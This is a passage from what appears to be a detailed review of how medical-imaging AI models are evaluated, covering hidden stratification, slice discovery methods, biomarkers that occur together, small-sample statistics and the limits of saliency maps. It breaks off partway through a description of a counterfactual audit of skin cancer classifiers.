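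In their main medical example, Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The training images came from four public collections, and the outside data were 71,433 images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. Over all the outside images, the correlation between home and outside accuracy was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 images (77% of the total), it was −0.60, meaning that models that were more accurate at home tended to be less accurate on that subset.

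### Whether the search created the result

Finding a negative correlation may prove little, because the method searches for one. With 71,433 images to choose from, it could find a correlation that reflects only chance differences between models.

Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by splitting the models into three groups. They used 60% for the search, 20% to choose the settings and 20% to measure the final correlation, so chance quirks of the first group should not recur in the last. But many of the models were closely related, so the team also ran the search on some families of neural network and tested the result on others. The correlation weakened but remained negative.

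They also compared the selected images with random subsets and with the hardest cases, meaning the images that the most models got wrong. The table gives some of the correlations for the chest X-rays.

| Images in the subset | Selected by OODSelect | Random | Hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 40,000 | −0.97 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
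| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The random subsets behave like the full dataset, so taking a smaller sample does not cause the reversal. The hardest cases produce at most a mild reversal. The search doesn't always find a large subset. In a collection of pictures of everyday objects in different artistic styles, the largest subset that met the team's standard for a negative correlation contained only 250 of 3,929 images.

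The evidence is weaker for the largest subsets. At 55,000 images, the correlation in this set of results is −0.46 instead of −0.60, and by 60,000 it has disappeared. The reversal is much clearer at 40,000 images, which is still 56% of the total.

The result for one of the pathology datasets is also less certain. For tissue images from one Camelyon17 hospital, the team reports a correlation of −0.62 on 60,000 images. But the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and is less sensitive to a few extreme ones, is 0.28 on the same images. A few unusual models may therefore have produced the negative figure. For the chest X-rays, both measures are strongly negative up to 50,000 images.

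These controls show that the chest X-ray result is not just an artifact of the models used in the search. But the final models classified the same images that the search selected, so the controls did not test the result on new patients.

### What a negative correlation means

Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The negative correlations support a weaker claim, that models with higher home accuracy tend to be less accurate on the subset. The model with the highest home accuracy need not be the worst there.

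The size of the subset can also exaggerate how many patients are affected. Suppose the models that are more accurate at the home hospital do worse on 10,000 images, and every model classifies another 30,000 correctly. Adding the second group raises every model's accuracy but doesn't change their ranking, so the correlation stays strongly negative. OODSelect could then return a subset of 40,000 images, although the better models do worse on only a quarter of them.

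The correlation also does not measure harm. A fall in accuracy on the subset from 80% to 79% would produce the same negative correlation as a fall from 80% to 50%, provided that the models followed the trend equally closely. The overall figures suggest that the losses were modest. The 55,000 selected images outnumber the rest by more than three to one, yet accuracy on all the images rose with home accuracy, so for each percentage point that better models lost on the subset, they must have gained more than three on the remaining images. Even measuring the loss would not show whether the extra errors were missed diseases or false alarms.

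A negative correlation could come from a spurious cue, but it could also come from wrong labels. If software has labelled a healthy chest as abnormal, a better model is more likely to classify it as healthy, and the test counts that answer as an error. The hardest cases should include many such images, but their correlation is only mildly negative, so wrong labels probably don't explain the whole result, though they may explain part of it.

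Salaudeen and colleagues looked for features that set the selected chest X-rays apart. Of these X-rays, 39% showed no abnormality, compared with 38% in the full dataset, so the search had not simply picked out healthy patients. The subset differed in the patients' sex and race and in how often the images showed medical devices or certain abnormalities of the lining around the lungs. But the researchers give figures for only one of the differences in abnormalities, and at seven percentage points it is far too small to define the group.

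Their interpretation still fits the COVID-19 findings. They argue that a cue can be common enough in both places to keep average accuracy high, even though models that rely on it misdiagnose the patients for whom it is misleading. A good average at the new hospital would not reveal these errors, nor would a rising line across models.

OODSelect requires hundreds or thousands of models, so it is mainly useful to researchers who build test datasets. A hospital considering one commercial product can't run it. The hospital could test the product on the published subset, but that subset is a list of images and doesn't describe a kind of patient, so doctors would not learn which of their own patients the product is likely to fail on.

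## Measuring performance on slices of patients

Evaluators can learn which patients a model is likely to fail on by measuring its performance separately on slices that a doctor would recognise, such as patients with and without a chest drain. This can uncover failures that are not visible in an average, but somebody has to find the right slices, and each slice needs enough patients for a reliable measurement.

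### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall and makes the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, but it is there because a doctor has already made the diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a model that reproduces a well-known design for reading the NIH chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and 80% had one. The AUC was 0.94 for the cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

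If the team had calculated all three AUCs with the same set of X-rays without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be 0.906, the weighted average of the other two. The reported overall AUC is 0.87, so the team probably calculated it on a somewhat different set of cases or labels.

Patients without a drain are a minority of the test set, but they are the ones a diagnosis could help. A patient with a drain is already being treated and usually faces little danger, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. A hospital that bought the model to catch cases its doctors had overlooked would be using it on patients without drains, for whom its AUC is 0.77.

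Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. One label covers several slices that nobody has labelled separately, and the model performs very differently on them. They found it where a slice was rare, had faint signs, was often mislabelled, or lacked a spurious cue, such as the drain, that was present in most other cases.

Their results for the Adelaide hip fracture model include examples of both faint signs and rarity. The model's AUC of 0.99 did not depend on the hospital's workflow. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the data by how far the bone had moved and where it had broken. The table gives some of the results.

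| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 99.6% |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 100% |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 98.3% |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 91.1% |

The model missed about 1 in 50 fractures overall, but 1 in 10 of the subtle ones. Only 6% of the fractures were subtle, so they had little effect on the overall figure. If the model had missed all 38 subtle fractures and its results on the rest had been the same, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 93%.

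### Three ways to find slices

The hip fracture table is an example of schema completion, in which an expert decides on a fuller list of categories and labels the test cases accordingly. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* similarly advises developers to mark out the relevant subsets of a test set and evaluate a product on each. Professional bodies could agree on such lists in advance, which would let hospitals compare products on the same slices. But experts can list only the categories they think of, and a new treatment or device can make a list out of date.

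Schema completion can also reveal performance gaps that hardly matter. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a model to sort X-rays of arms and hands into normal and abnormal. It had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the images with degenerative disease were labelled abnormal in the original data, so the model had learned from many mislabelled examples. The researchers thought the gap was unlikely to harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

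In error auditing, someone first looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the chest drains, and then labels only the slices that seem to matter. This takes less work and can reveal a slice that nobody had thought of. But a rare slice may produce only two or three errors, too few for an auditor to notice a pattern.

The third method uses an algorithm to group the cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means clustering to the numbers that each model calculates from an image just before it gives its answer. This divides the cases into k groups with similar numbers. They then compared groups with high and low error rates. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of the cases in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. A doctor looking at the two groups would probably have noticed the difference.

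The same clustering method failed on the arm and hand X-rays. Metal implants appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group, even though the model's performance on X-rays with implants was very different from its average. Clustering can separate a slice only if the numbers it uses differ between that slice and the other cases.

### Automated slice discovery

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a method that searches for slices and also describes them in words. It needs a set of images with correct labels and the model's predictions for them, but no access to the inside of the model. A hospital could therefore use it on a commercial product. It has three steps:

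1. A separate network, trained on images and accompanying text, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings, and the network can embed phrases in the same way.
2. A clustering algorithm looks for groups of images that resemble each other and on which the model makes the same kind of error.
3. The method averages the embeddings in each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

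In the second step, the algorithm measures how well an image fits group j by

P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

where z is the image's embedding, y its correct label and ŷ the model's prediction. The setting γ controls how much the errors count. At zero, the algorithm groups images by resemblance alone. At a very high value, it puts all missed cases together even if they have little else in common.

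Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had at least one slice on which they knew the model did badly, either because the slice was rare, because its labels were often wrong or because the model relied on a spurious cue. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs with a spurious cue, 41% of the time it ranked the slice's correct name first among thousands of phrases.

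Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices, even though the researchers had chosen settings with large gaps in performance. They warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security. For photographs with a spurious cue, a much simpler method, which only sorted each class's images into correct and incorrect predictions, did better than Domino's clustering. This probably worked because most of the cases missed by a model that relies on a cue lack that cue. The radiologist found the problem with chest drains by looking through the missed cases.

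In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to use radiologists' reports and the technical details stored with each X-ray. To test it, they trained pneumothorax models on data in which tubes and other support devices were more common in patients without the disease, the reverse of the usual pattern. The affected group made up 47% of all the models' errors. Among the ten images that the method placed most firmly in its best slice, the group's average share was 57% when the method used images alone and 64% when it also used the technical details. The words that distinguished the slice's reports included "tube" and "line", which would have helped a doctor find the cause.

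The method was less reliable when the problem came from wrong labels. Only three of seven versions did better than taking all the errors, and with the technical details alone, more than half the runs found no usable slice. Each test set had 300 images, 20% of them from the affected group. Results improved for every version when the researchers raised that share to 30%.

A description that fits a slice may not explain why the model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods such as Domino get their descriptions from a separate network, which has no connection to the diagnostic model's own reasoning. CB-SLICE instead works on models that first estimate recognisable concepts, such as "asymmetry" in a skin lesion, and then diagnose from those estimates alone. It changes one concept at a time to find which ones affect the wrong answers most, and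 groups the errors by these concepts, so its explanations come from the model itself. But it can't analyse an ordinary diagnostic network, which has no such layer of concepts.

### Slices the records do not describe

Evaluators usually start by grouping patients by information in their records, such as age and sex. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared such slices with the groups that a version of Domino found. They trained one model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and another to detect skin cancer.

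On the chest X-rays, the method repeatedly found groups with accuracy below 60%, although most groups had around 90%. Slicing by 20 recorded attributes revealed no group with accuracy that low. The low-accuracy groups didn't correspond to any particular age, sex or ethnicity, so a doctor could not have recognised them from the records.

In the most striking result, the model's accuracy was 5% on a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions. It got only about 37 of the 738 right, so nearly all its errors must have been false alarms. The low accuracy may be due more to how rare skin cancer was in the data than to a special type of lesion. The method groups images partly by the model's predictions. If it gathers lesions that the model flagged, the group's accuracy is the positive predictive value, which is usually low when almost every lesion is benign. However, the groups in the skin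 data also matched visible features such as the colour and size of the lesions, so the predictions alone did not determine them.

Records are often incomplete or wrong as well. *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* reports missing data and impossible values in the patient information for its test set, which came from an established screening service. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, try to fill such gaps from the images. In their method, CAPRA, separate networks estimate facts such as the patient's age group or the quality of the image. A small set of images with known facts then serves to correct the estimates:

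q = (1 − λ) × p + λ × c

Here p is the network's probability that an image belongs to a slice, adjusted for overconfidence, and c is how often the same prediction was correct in the small set. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the adjusted probability that an image is blurred is 95%, but only 70% of the images the network labelled blurred in the small set were blurred. With λ at 0.5, CAPRA would use a probability of 82.5%.

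On photographs of the retina, the resulting groups matched the patients' recorded age groups in 83% of cases, compared with 38% when the researchers grouped images by appearance alone. The largest gap in the retinal photographs was between age groups, at 18 percentage points, while the largest in the skin lesion images was between parts of the body, at 50 points. A list of slices that works for one type of image may therefore miss the main problem in another.

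Estimating which slice each patient belongs to tends to make performance gaps look smaller. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 94% in one slice and 77% in another of equal size, and the estimates randomly put 20% of patients in the wrong slice. The measured sensitivities would be about 91% and 80%, so the gap would shrink from 17 points to 10. Li and colleagues stress that their estimates are not a substitute for real records and that the method needs testing at more hospitals.

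Some slices may depend on properties of an image that neither records nor doctors would describe. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, who work at the company AZmed, group X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contain. A Fourier transform breaks an image down into wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe sharp edges and noise. For each frequency r, the method averages the strength of the patterns in all directions:

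P(r) = average of |F(u, v)| over all points where √(u² + v²) = r

F(u, v) is the Fourier transform of the image. The values of P form a profile of the image, and the method groups images with similarly shaped profiles.

Halimi and colleagues trained models on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on three other collections. The models' AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and mix of ill and healthy patients, sometimes almost twice as much, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH X-rays, the worst slice had an AUC of 0.645, while slices by age, sex and the direction of the X-ray had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.86.

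That worst slice appears to be the leftover category, which combined every group with fewer than ten images, since the two have the same AUC. Its images have only their unusualness in common. In two of nine comparisons, the leftover category had a higher AUC than the full test set. The method might help a hospital flag unusual images for extra checking, but it wouldn't tell doctors what is wrong with them.

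### Linked biomarkers in cancer

Slices can also show whether a model has learned to recognise a particular feature of a tumour or a different feature that often accompanies it. Doctors choose some cancer treatments based on biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene. Detecting biomarkers normally requires a laboratory test, but researchers have trained models to predict them from ordinary images of tumour tissue. For bowel cancer, *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* reported an AUC of 0.94 for microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair, and 0.82 for mutations in the BRAF gene. The review *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* describes the performance of both predictions as clinical-grade.

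The two biomarkers often occur together, which makes such scores hard to interpret. Consider 1,000 invented patients:

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| No MSI | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A model that recognises MSI perfectly but can't detect BRAF mutations at all would have an AUC of 0.75 for predicting BRAF mutations. Among the 150 patients with MSI, its AUC would be 0.5.

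In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in data from 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer. They first identified biomarkers that occurred together more or less often than chance would explain. Then they measured how well several types of model predicted one biomarker among patients who had the same status for another.

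Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* reports that the AUC for BRAF mutations dropped substantially when the researchers compared only patients with the same MSI status. The AUC for MSI also dropped when they compared only patients with the same BRAF status. Confusing the two could lead to the wrong treatment, because MSI predicts a good response to certain immunotherapies, while doctors treat tumours that have a common BRAF mutation with drugs that target that mutation.

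The researchers also sliced by tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. The file gives these AUCs for models built on one large foundation model:

| Biomarker and patients | All grades | One grade only |
|---|---|---|
| TP53 mutation, endometrial cancer, training collection | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| TP53 mutation, endometrial cancer, outside collection | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |
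| Oestrogen receptor, breast cancer, White patients | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |

Another type of model predicted TP53 mutations in high-grade endometrial tumours with an AUC of 0.70 in the training collection and 0.36 in the outside one. Dawood and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that high-grade tumours were more likely than lower-grade ones to have TP53 mutations in the training collection, but less likely in the outside collection. That can't be the whole explanation, because comparing only high-grade tumours should remove most of the influence of grade.

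For some biomarkers, the images added little to what a pathologist already knew. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* reports accuracy scores of just over 80% for the models and about 75% for predictions from the grade alone. Reporting only the first figure would make the model seem more useful than it is.

A lower AUC within one grade doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. If a mutation makes tumours grow more aggressively, a high grade is partly an effect of the mutation, and comparing tumours of the same grade removes some of the real evidence of the mutation. The team also trained a separate model for each grade of breast cancer. The AUC of these models for TP53 mutations was about 0.73, compared with 0.84 for a model trained on all grades. But each separate model was trained on fewer patients, which could explain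 part of the difference.

The evidence is stronger when performance also falls in a collection where the biomarkers are linked differently, as it did for endometrial cancer. Dawood and colleagues conclude that such models can help decide which patients to test first, but should not replace the laboratory test.

### Small slices and many comparisons

A slice often contains too few patients for a precise estimate. The hip fracture model found about 34 of the 38 subtle fractures. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from roughly 75% to 97%, so the model might miss as many as one subtle fracture in four or as few as one in 33. For all 643 fractures, the interval is about 97% to 99%. The two intervals barely overlap, if at all, so the model very probably does worse on subtle fractures, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

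Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either side of 90% would take about 385 subtle fractures. If subtle fractures still made up 6% of all fractures, the test set would need about 6,500 fractures, ten times as many as in the Adelaide data. Researchers can reach 385 faster by deliberately collecting subtle cases, as long as they don't use the enriched test set to calculate an overall score.

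Even a perfect result on a small slice is weak evidence of safety. If a model finds all 30 cases in a slice, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

Testing many slices creates the opposite problem, because some will look bad by chance. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 90% everywhere, and evaluators test it on 20 separate slices with 40 ill patients each. There is about a 58% chance that at least one slice will show a sensitivity of 80% or less. An evaluator who reported only the worst slice would often report a weakness that the model doesn't have.

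One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each slice. With 20 slices and the usual 5% significance threshold, the simplest correction lowers the threshold for each slice to 0.25%. This reduces false alarms but makes real gaps in small slices even harder to detect. Dawood and colleagues used a less strict correction when they searched for linked biomarkers. They recommend planning studies so that each slice has enough patients, not just the whole sample.

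Automated slice discovery needs particular care because it searches for groups with many errors. Evaluators can find the slices in one set of patients, then measure the model's performance on the same slices in a different set. Bissoto and colleagues did this, unlike the OODSelect researchers. A gap that reappears in new patients is unlikely to be a product of the search.

### What a gap between slices can mean

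Even a large, well-measured gap may have a cause other than a shortcut. In the pneumothorax study, 90% of the model's flags were correct for X-rays with a drain, compared with 60% for those without. Part of that gap could come from a difference in prevalence between the two groups. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% in both groups would have a positive predictive value of 90% if 36% of the patients had a pneumothorax, and 61% if 9% did.

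Prevalence doesn't affect the AUC, so it can't explain the gap between 0.94 and 0.77, but differences in difficulty might. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and a small one is harder to see. The slice without drains may include patients whose doctors had decided to wait, as well as patients whom nobody had diagnosed. The model would probably do worse on small pneumothoraces even if it ignored drains.

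Slices also overlap, so errors that seem to be due to one characteristic can be due to another. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined a model for breast X-rays and accounted for the links between patients' race, age, breast density and type of abnormality. Architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality, but race and breast density had no significant association with that risk.

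*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing a model's performance across patient groups requires explicit assumptions about what causes the difference between groups. It proves that even the best possible model will generally perform differently in groups whose patients differ. Suppose a model detects 98% of pneumonias with clear signs and 80% of those with faint signs, wherever the patients come from. Its sensitivity will be 96% on a hospital ward where 90% of pneumonias have clear signs, but 89% at a clinic where only half do.

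To check for this, Pfohl and colleagues weight the full set of patients to match the group, then compare the model's performance on that weighted set with its performance in the group. In the example, the evaluators would weight all the pneumonia cases so that half had clear signs. The weighted sensitivity would be 89%, the same as at the clinic, so the mix of clear and faint cases would explain the whole gap.

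Which variable to match depends on why the groups are assumed to differ. If the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, matching on diagnosis is enough for a model that doesn't use group membership. If the groups have different kinds of images, but the same image implies the same risk in both, evaluators must match on image features instead. In more complicated cases, neither adjustment works by itself. Pfohl and colleagues confirmed these results on simulated data and applied the method to American census data, but did not test it on medical images.

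Matching can also hide a real fault. If a model detected only 30% of faint pneumonias everywhere, perhaps because its training data contained too few of them, the weighted comparison would still find no unexplained gap. Similarly, if a pneumothorax model does worse in the emergency department than in intensive care, matching patients on the presence of a chest drain might make the gap disappear. Drains would then explain the gap, but evaluators would be wrong to dismiss it, because the model's reliance on drains could endanger emergency patients.

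No adjustment can make up for patients who are missing from the data. Suppose doctors at one hospital order X-rays for mild symptoms, while doctors at another order them only for severe symptoms. The data will lack the second hospital's mild pneumonia cases, so the model may appear to perform equally well at both hospitals and still fail on patients who were never X-rayed. Pfohl and colleagues show that when a patient's inclusion in the data depends on both disease and group, even a model that is optimal on the available data may give misleading risk estimates for the full population.

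Doctors should know that the model's AUC is 0.77 for patients without a drain, whatever the reason, but developers need to know the reason to improve it. If the model relies on drains, training it on more X-rays of untreated patients might help it learn the signs in the lung. If small pneumothoraces are simply hard to see, it may need sharper images. Comparing slices can't distinguish between these explanations, because patients with and without drains differ in other ways too.

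## Checking what the model relies on

An experiment can show whether a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains, which comparing slices can't settle. Evaluators could edit the drain out of X-rays that show one and run the model again. If the scores fall although the lungs haven't changed, the model was using the drain.

Checking what a model relies on is useful because two models with the same score can use different evidence. If every pneumothorax in a test set has a chest drain, no subset of the test set can distinguish a model that detects drains from one that detects the edge of the collapsed lung. In an emergency department, the drain detector would miss nearly every new case because few of those patients have drains yet. Evaluators who knew what each model used could predict that failure before it harmed anyone.

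*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) describes the horse after which this problem is often named. In early 20th-century Germany, Hans appeared to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended changes in his handler's expression and posture. A longer arithmetic test with the same handler would not have revealed this.

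### Five kinds of check

The main methods differ in what evaluators have to supply and what they get back.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | An image and the model | A picture marking the regions that most influenced the answer |
| Counterfactual image | An image, the model and usually a second network that edits images | An altered image that gets a different answer |
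| Masking | Test images with one region hidden | The model's score without that region |
| Probe | The model's internal numbers and a known fact about each patient, such as age | How well those numbers predict the fact |
| Encoding test | The training data, a known fact about each patient and the means to retrain the model | Whether the model treats patients differently when it encodes the fact more or less strongly |

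Saliency maps are by far the most common of these in medical imaging. Doctors may also see them, because many companies that sell chest X-ray software display them beside the result.

### How a saliency map works

Grad-CAM, a widely used method, starts from grids of numbers that a neural network calculates on the way to its answer. Each grid, called a feature map, records how strongly one visual pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM first gives each pattern k a weight:

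αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here y is the model's score for the disease, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The derivative measures how much the score would change if the pattern were slightly stronger in that cell, so αₖ is the pattern's average influence. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map keeps only the regions that raise the score. Software stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

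In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested how well such maps locate disease. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of X-rays, and a separate group outlined the same findings for comparison. The team produced maps with seven methods, including Grad-CAM. One measure was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the most important point on the map fell inside the first two radiologists' outline. The second group also marked one point for each finding.

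Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists', and 66% lower for lung lesions. The comparison favoured the maps, since it covered only X-rays on which the model had correctly detected the finding.

A high diagnostic score did not guarantee an accurate map. The model detected tubes, pacemakers and other support devices with an AUC of 0.969, yet the map's brightest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Coarse resolution may partly explain this. The Grad-CAM grid had 14 by 14 cells and the X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered a square roughly 140 pixels wide. The maps were worst for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

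When a map misses the disease, the model may have used something else, in which case the map is a useful warning. Or the model may have used the disease and the map may be wrong. Saporta and colleagues call this second possibility a "nightmare scenario" because a faulty map could lead developers to reject a sound model. It isn't possible to tell from their data which explanation is correct.

One way to test maps without using doctors' outlines is to reveal an image bit by bit, starting with the regions that the map ranks highest, and record how quickly the model's original answer returns. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* applied this test to chest X-rays. The best method scored 0.735, but a random map scored 0.683, higher than Grad-CAM at 0.594. The researchers advised caution about the test because they thought Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused than the winner's,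 and a related measure supported that impression. They may be right, but a map that looks sensible to a person doesn't necessarily show what the model relies on.

### Where, but not what

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known objection to these maps in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argued that a map can mark the region that influenced a model but doesn't show what in that region mattered. If the brightest area on a pneumonia patient's X-ray covers part of the lung, the model may have used the cloudy patch there, the outline of the heart, or a texture that the X-ray machine produced.

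A Grad-CAM heatmap can look the same for different features because the formula adds the weighted values of all the feature maps in each cell. Suppose a network has one feature map for cloudy patches, with a weight of 0.5, and another for tubes, with a weight of 2. If a cell over the lung has a cloudy-patch value of 8 and a tube value of 0, its brightness is 0.5 × 8, or 4. If the cloudy-patch value is 0 and the tube value is 2, the brightness is 2 × 2, also 4. The cell looks the same whether the model detected pneumonia or a tube lying over that part of the lung.

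The viewer has to supply the missing information. Ghassemi and her co-authors warn that people tend to assume the model used whatever they would have used themselves, which is a form of confirmation bias. A radiologist who sees a cloudy patch in a highlighted lung may conclude that the model recognised the patch, and so trust the model more than the evidence justifies.

Some features have no specific location for a map to mark. An image's overall colour and sharpness are spread over every pixel, and the noise from a particular scanner usually is too. It would have been difficult to tell from a map whether the COVID-19 models that could exploit differences in contrast and sharpness were doing so.

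The objection also applies to regulation. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* points out that many AI devices cleared in the United States use models that people can't interpret directly. Requiring explanations for these devices' outputs would in practice mean adding explanations produced after the fact, which the article cautions against.

### Looking for a cue nobody suspects

Even an imperfect map might be useful if it alerted developers to an unexpected cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with cues they had planted, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one experiment, they added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty, then trained models to estimate the stage of a child's bone development from a hand X-ray. In others, they used a stripe pattern or a blurred background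 instead of the tag.

Before testing any explanation, the researchers checked that the models used the cue. They took untagged images that a model had not classified as "before puberty" and added the tag. If the model switched to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time, they counted it as relying on the cue. They also trained normal models, which switched less than 10% of the time.

They then scored the visual similarity of the saliency maps. Scores from 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity, and scores above 0.75 indicate high similarity. The table gives the results for the tag. The middle column covers plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

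| Maps compared | Three methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-reliant model on tagged images, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Cue-reliant model and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

On images with the tag, the maps marked it when the model relied on it, but also, only somewhat less clearly, when the model ignored it. A developer might therefore discard a sound model. Guided backpropagation was best at marking the tag, but on untagged images it produced almost the same maps for models that relied on the tag and models that ignored it, so a developer would have had no warning. None of the methods reliably showed that a model relied on the blurred background.

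The other three methods produced maps that differed more between the models. But in practice, a developer has one model and no normal copy to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method called TCAV, which works with concepts instead of regions. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as hospital tags. TCAV then finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to the concept and measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the maps, but it was less reliable at detecting the blur. It also can't test for a concept the user hasn't thought of.

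Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated whether they would recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw explanations. When the model relied on a cue and participants had not been told to look for one, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with each of the three types of explanation tested. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. When participants knew which cues might be present, the median fell to 2 with TCAV and stayed at 3 with the other two types.

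This part of the study used a model that recognised dog breeds. Radiologists know much better what belongs on an X-ray, so they might notice a hospital tag more readily, but a faint blur would probably escape them too. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different way to measure whether explanations can reveal an unknown cue, and finds that some may be able to.

### Turning explanations into experiments

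Defenders of explanations can accept most of these findings, because a map can be useful without proving anything if it gives researchers an idea to test in another way. In the COVID-19 study, for example, the maps drew attention to the side markers, and the team then tested their effect by swapping them between X-rays.

Ghassemi herself supports this use. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her talks, says explanations "can and should be used to audit and monitor" AI systems. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether an explanation should reassure a doctor about a particular patient. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) takes a more favourable view of explanations in medical practice and replies to several of the criticisms.

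An audit needs many images. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) notes that several groups who built COVID-19 detectors published only one to three saliency maps each. Suppose a model uses a spurious cue in 20% of its decisions, and a map reveals the cue whenever the model uses it. Three randomly chosen maps would still miss the cue 51% of the time, whereas 30 maps would miss it about 0.1% of the time. The risk is greater if the developers choose maps because they look convincing. Spectral relevance analysis reduces the work by grouping the maps of many images, so that a person can look for recurring patterns.

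The most thorough audit of this kind examined five skin cancer classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps that consumers could already use. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used counterfactual images because skin features such as colour and texture overlap, which makes them hard to separate on a map. The audit had four steps:

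1. For each classifier, the team trained networks to edit pictures of moles and melanomas. From one picture, a network made a version that the classifier rated benign and a version that it rated malignant. Training rewarded changes that looked realistic and affected the classifier's answer, and discouraged all others.
2. The team discarded pairs that contained visible flaws or did not get opposite answers.
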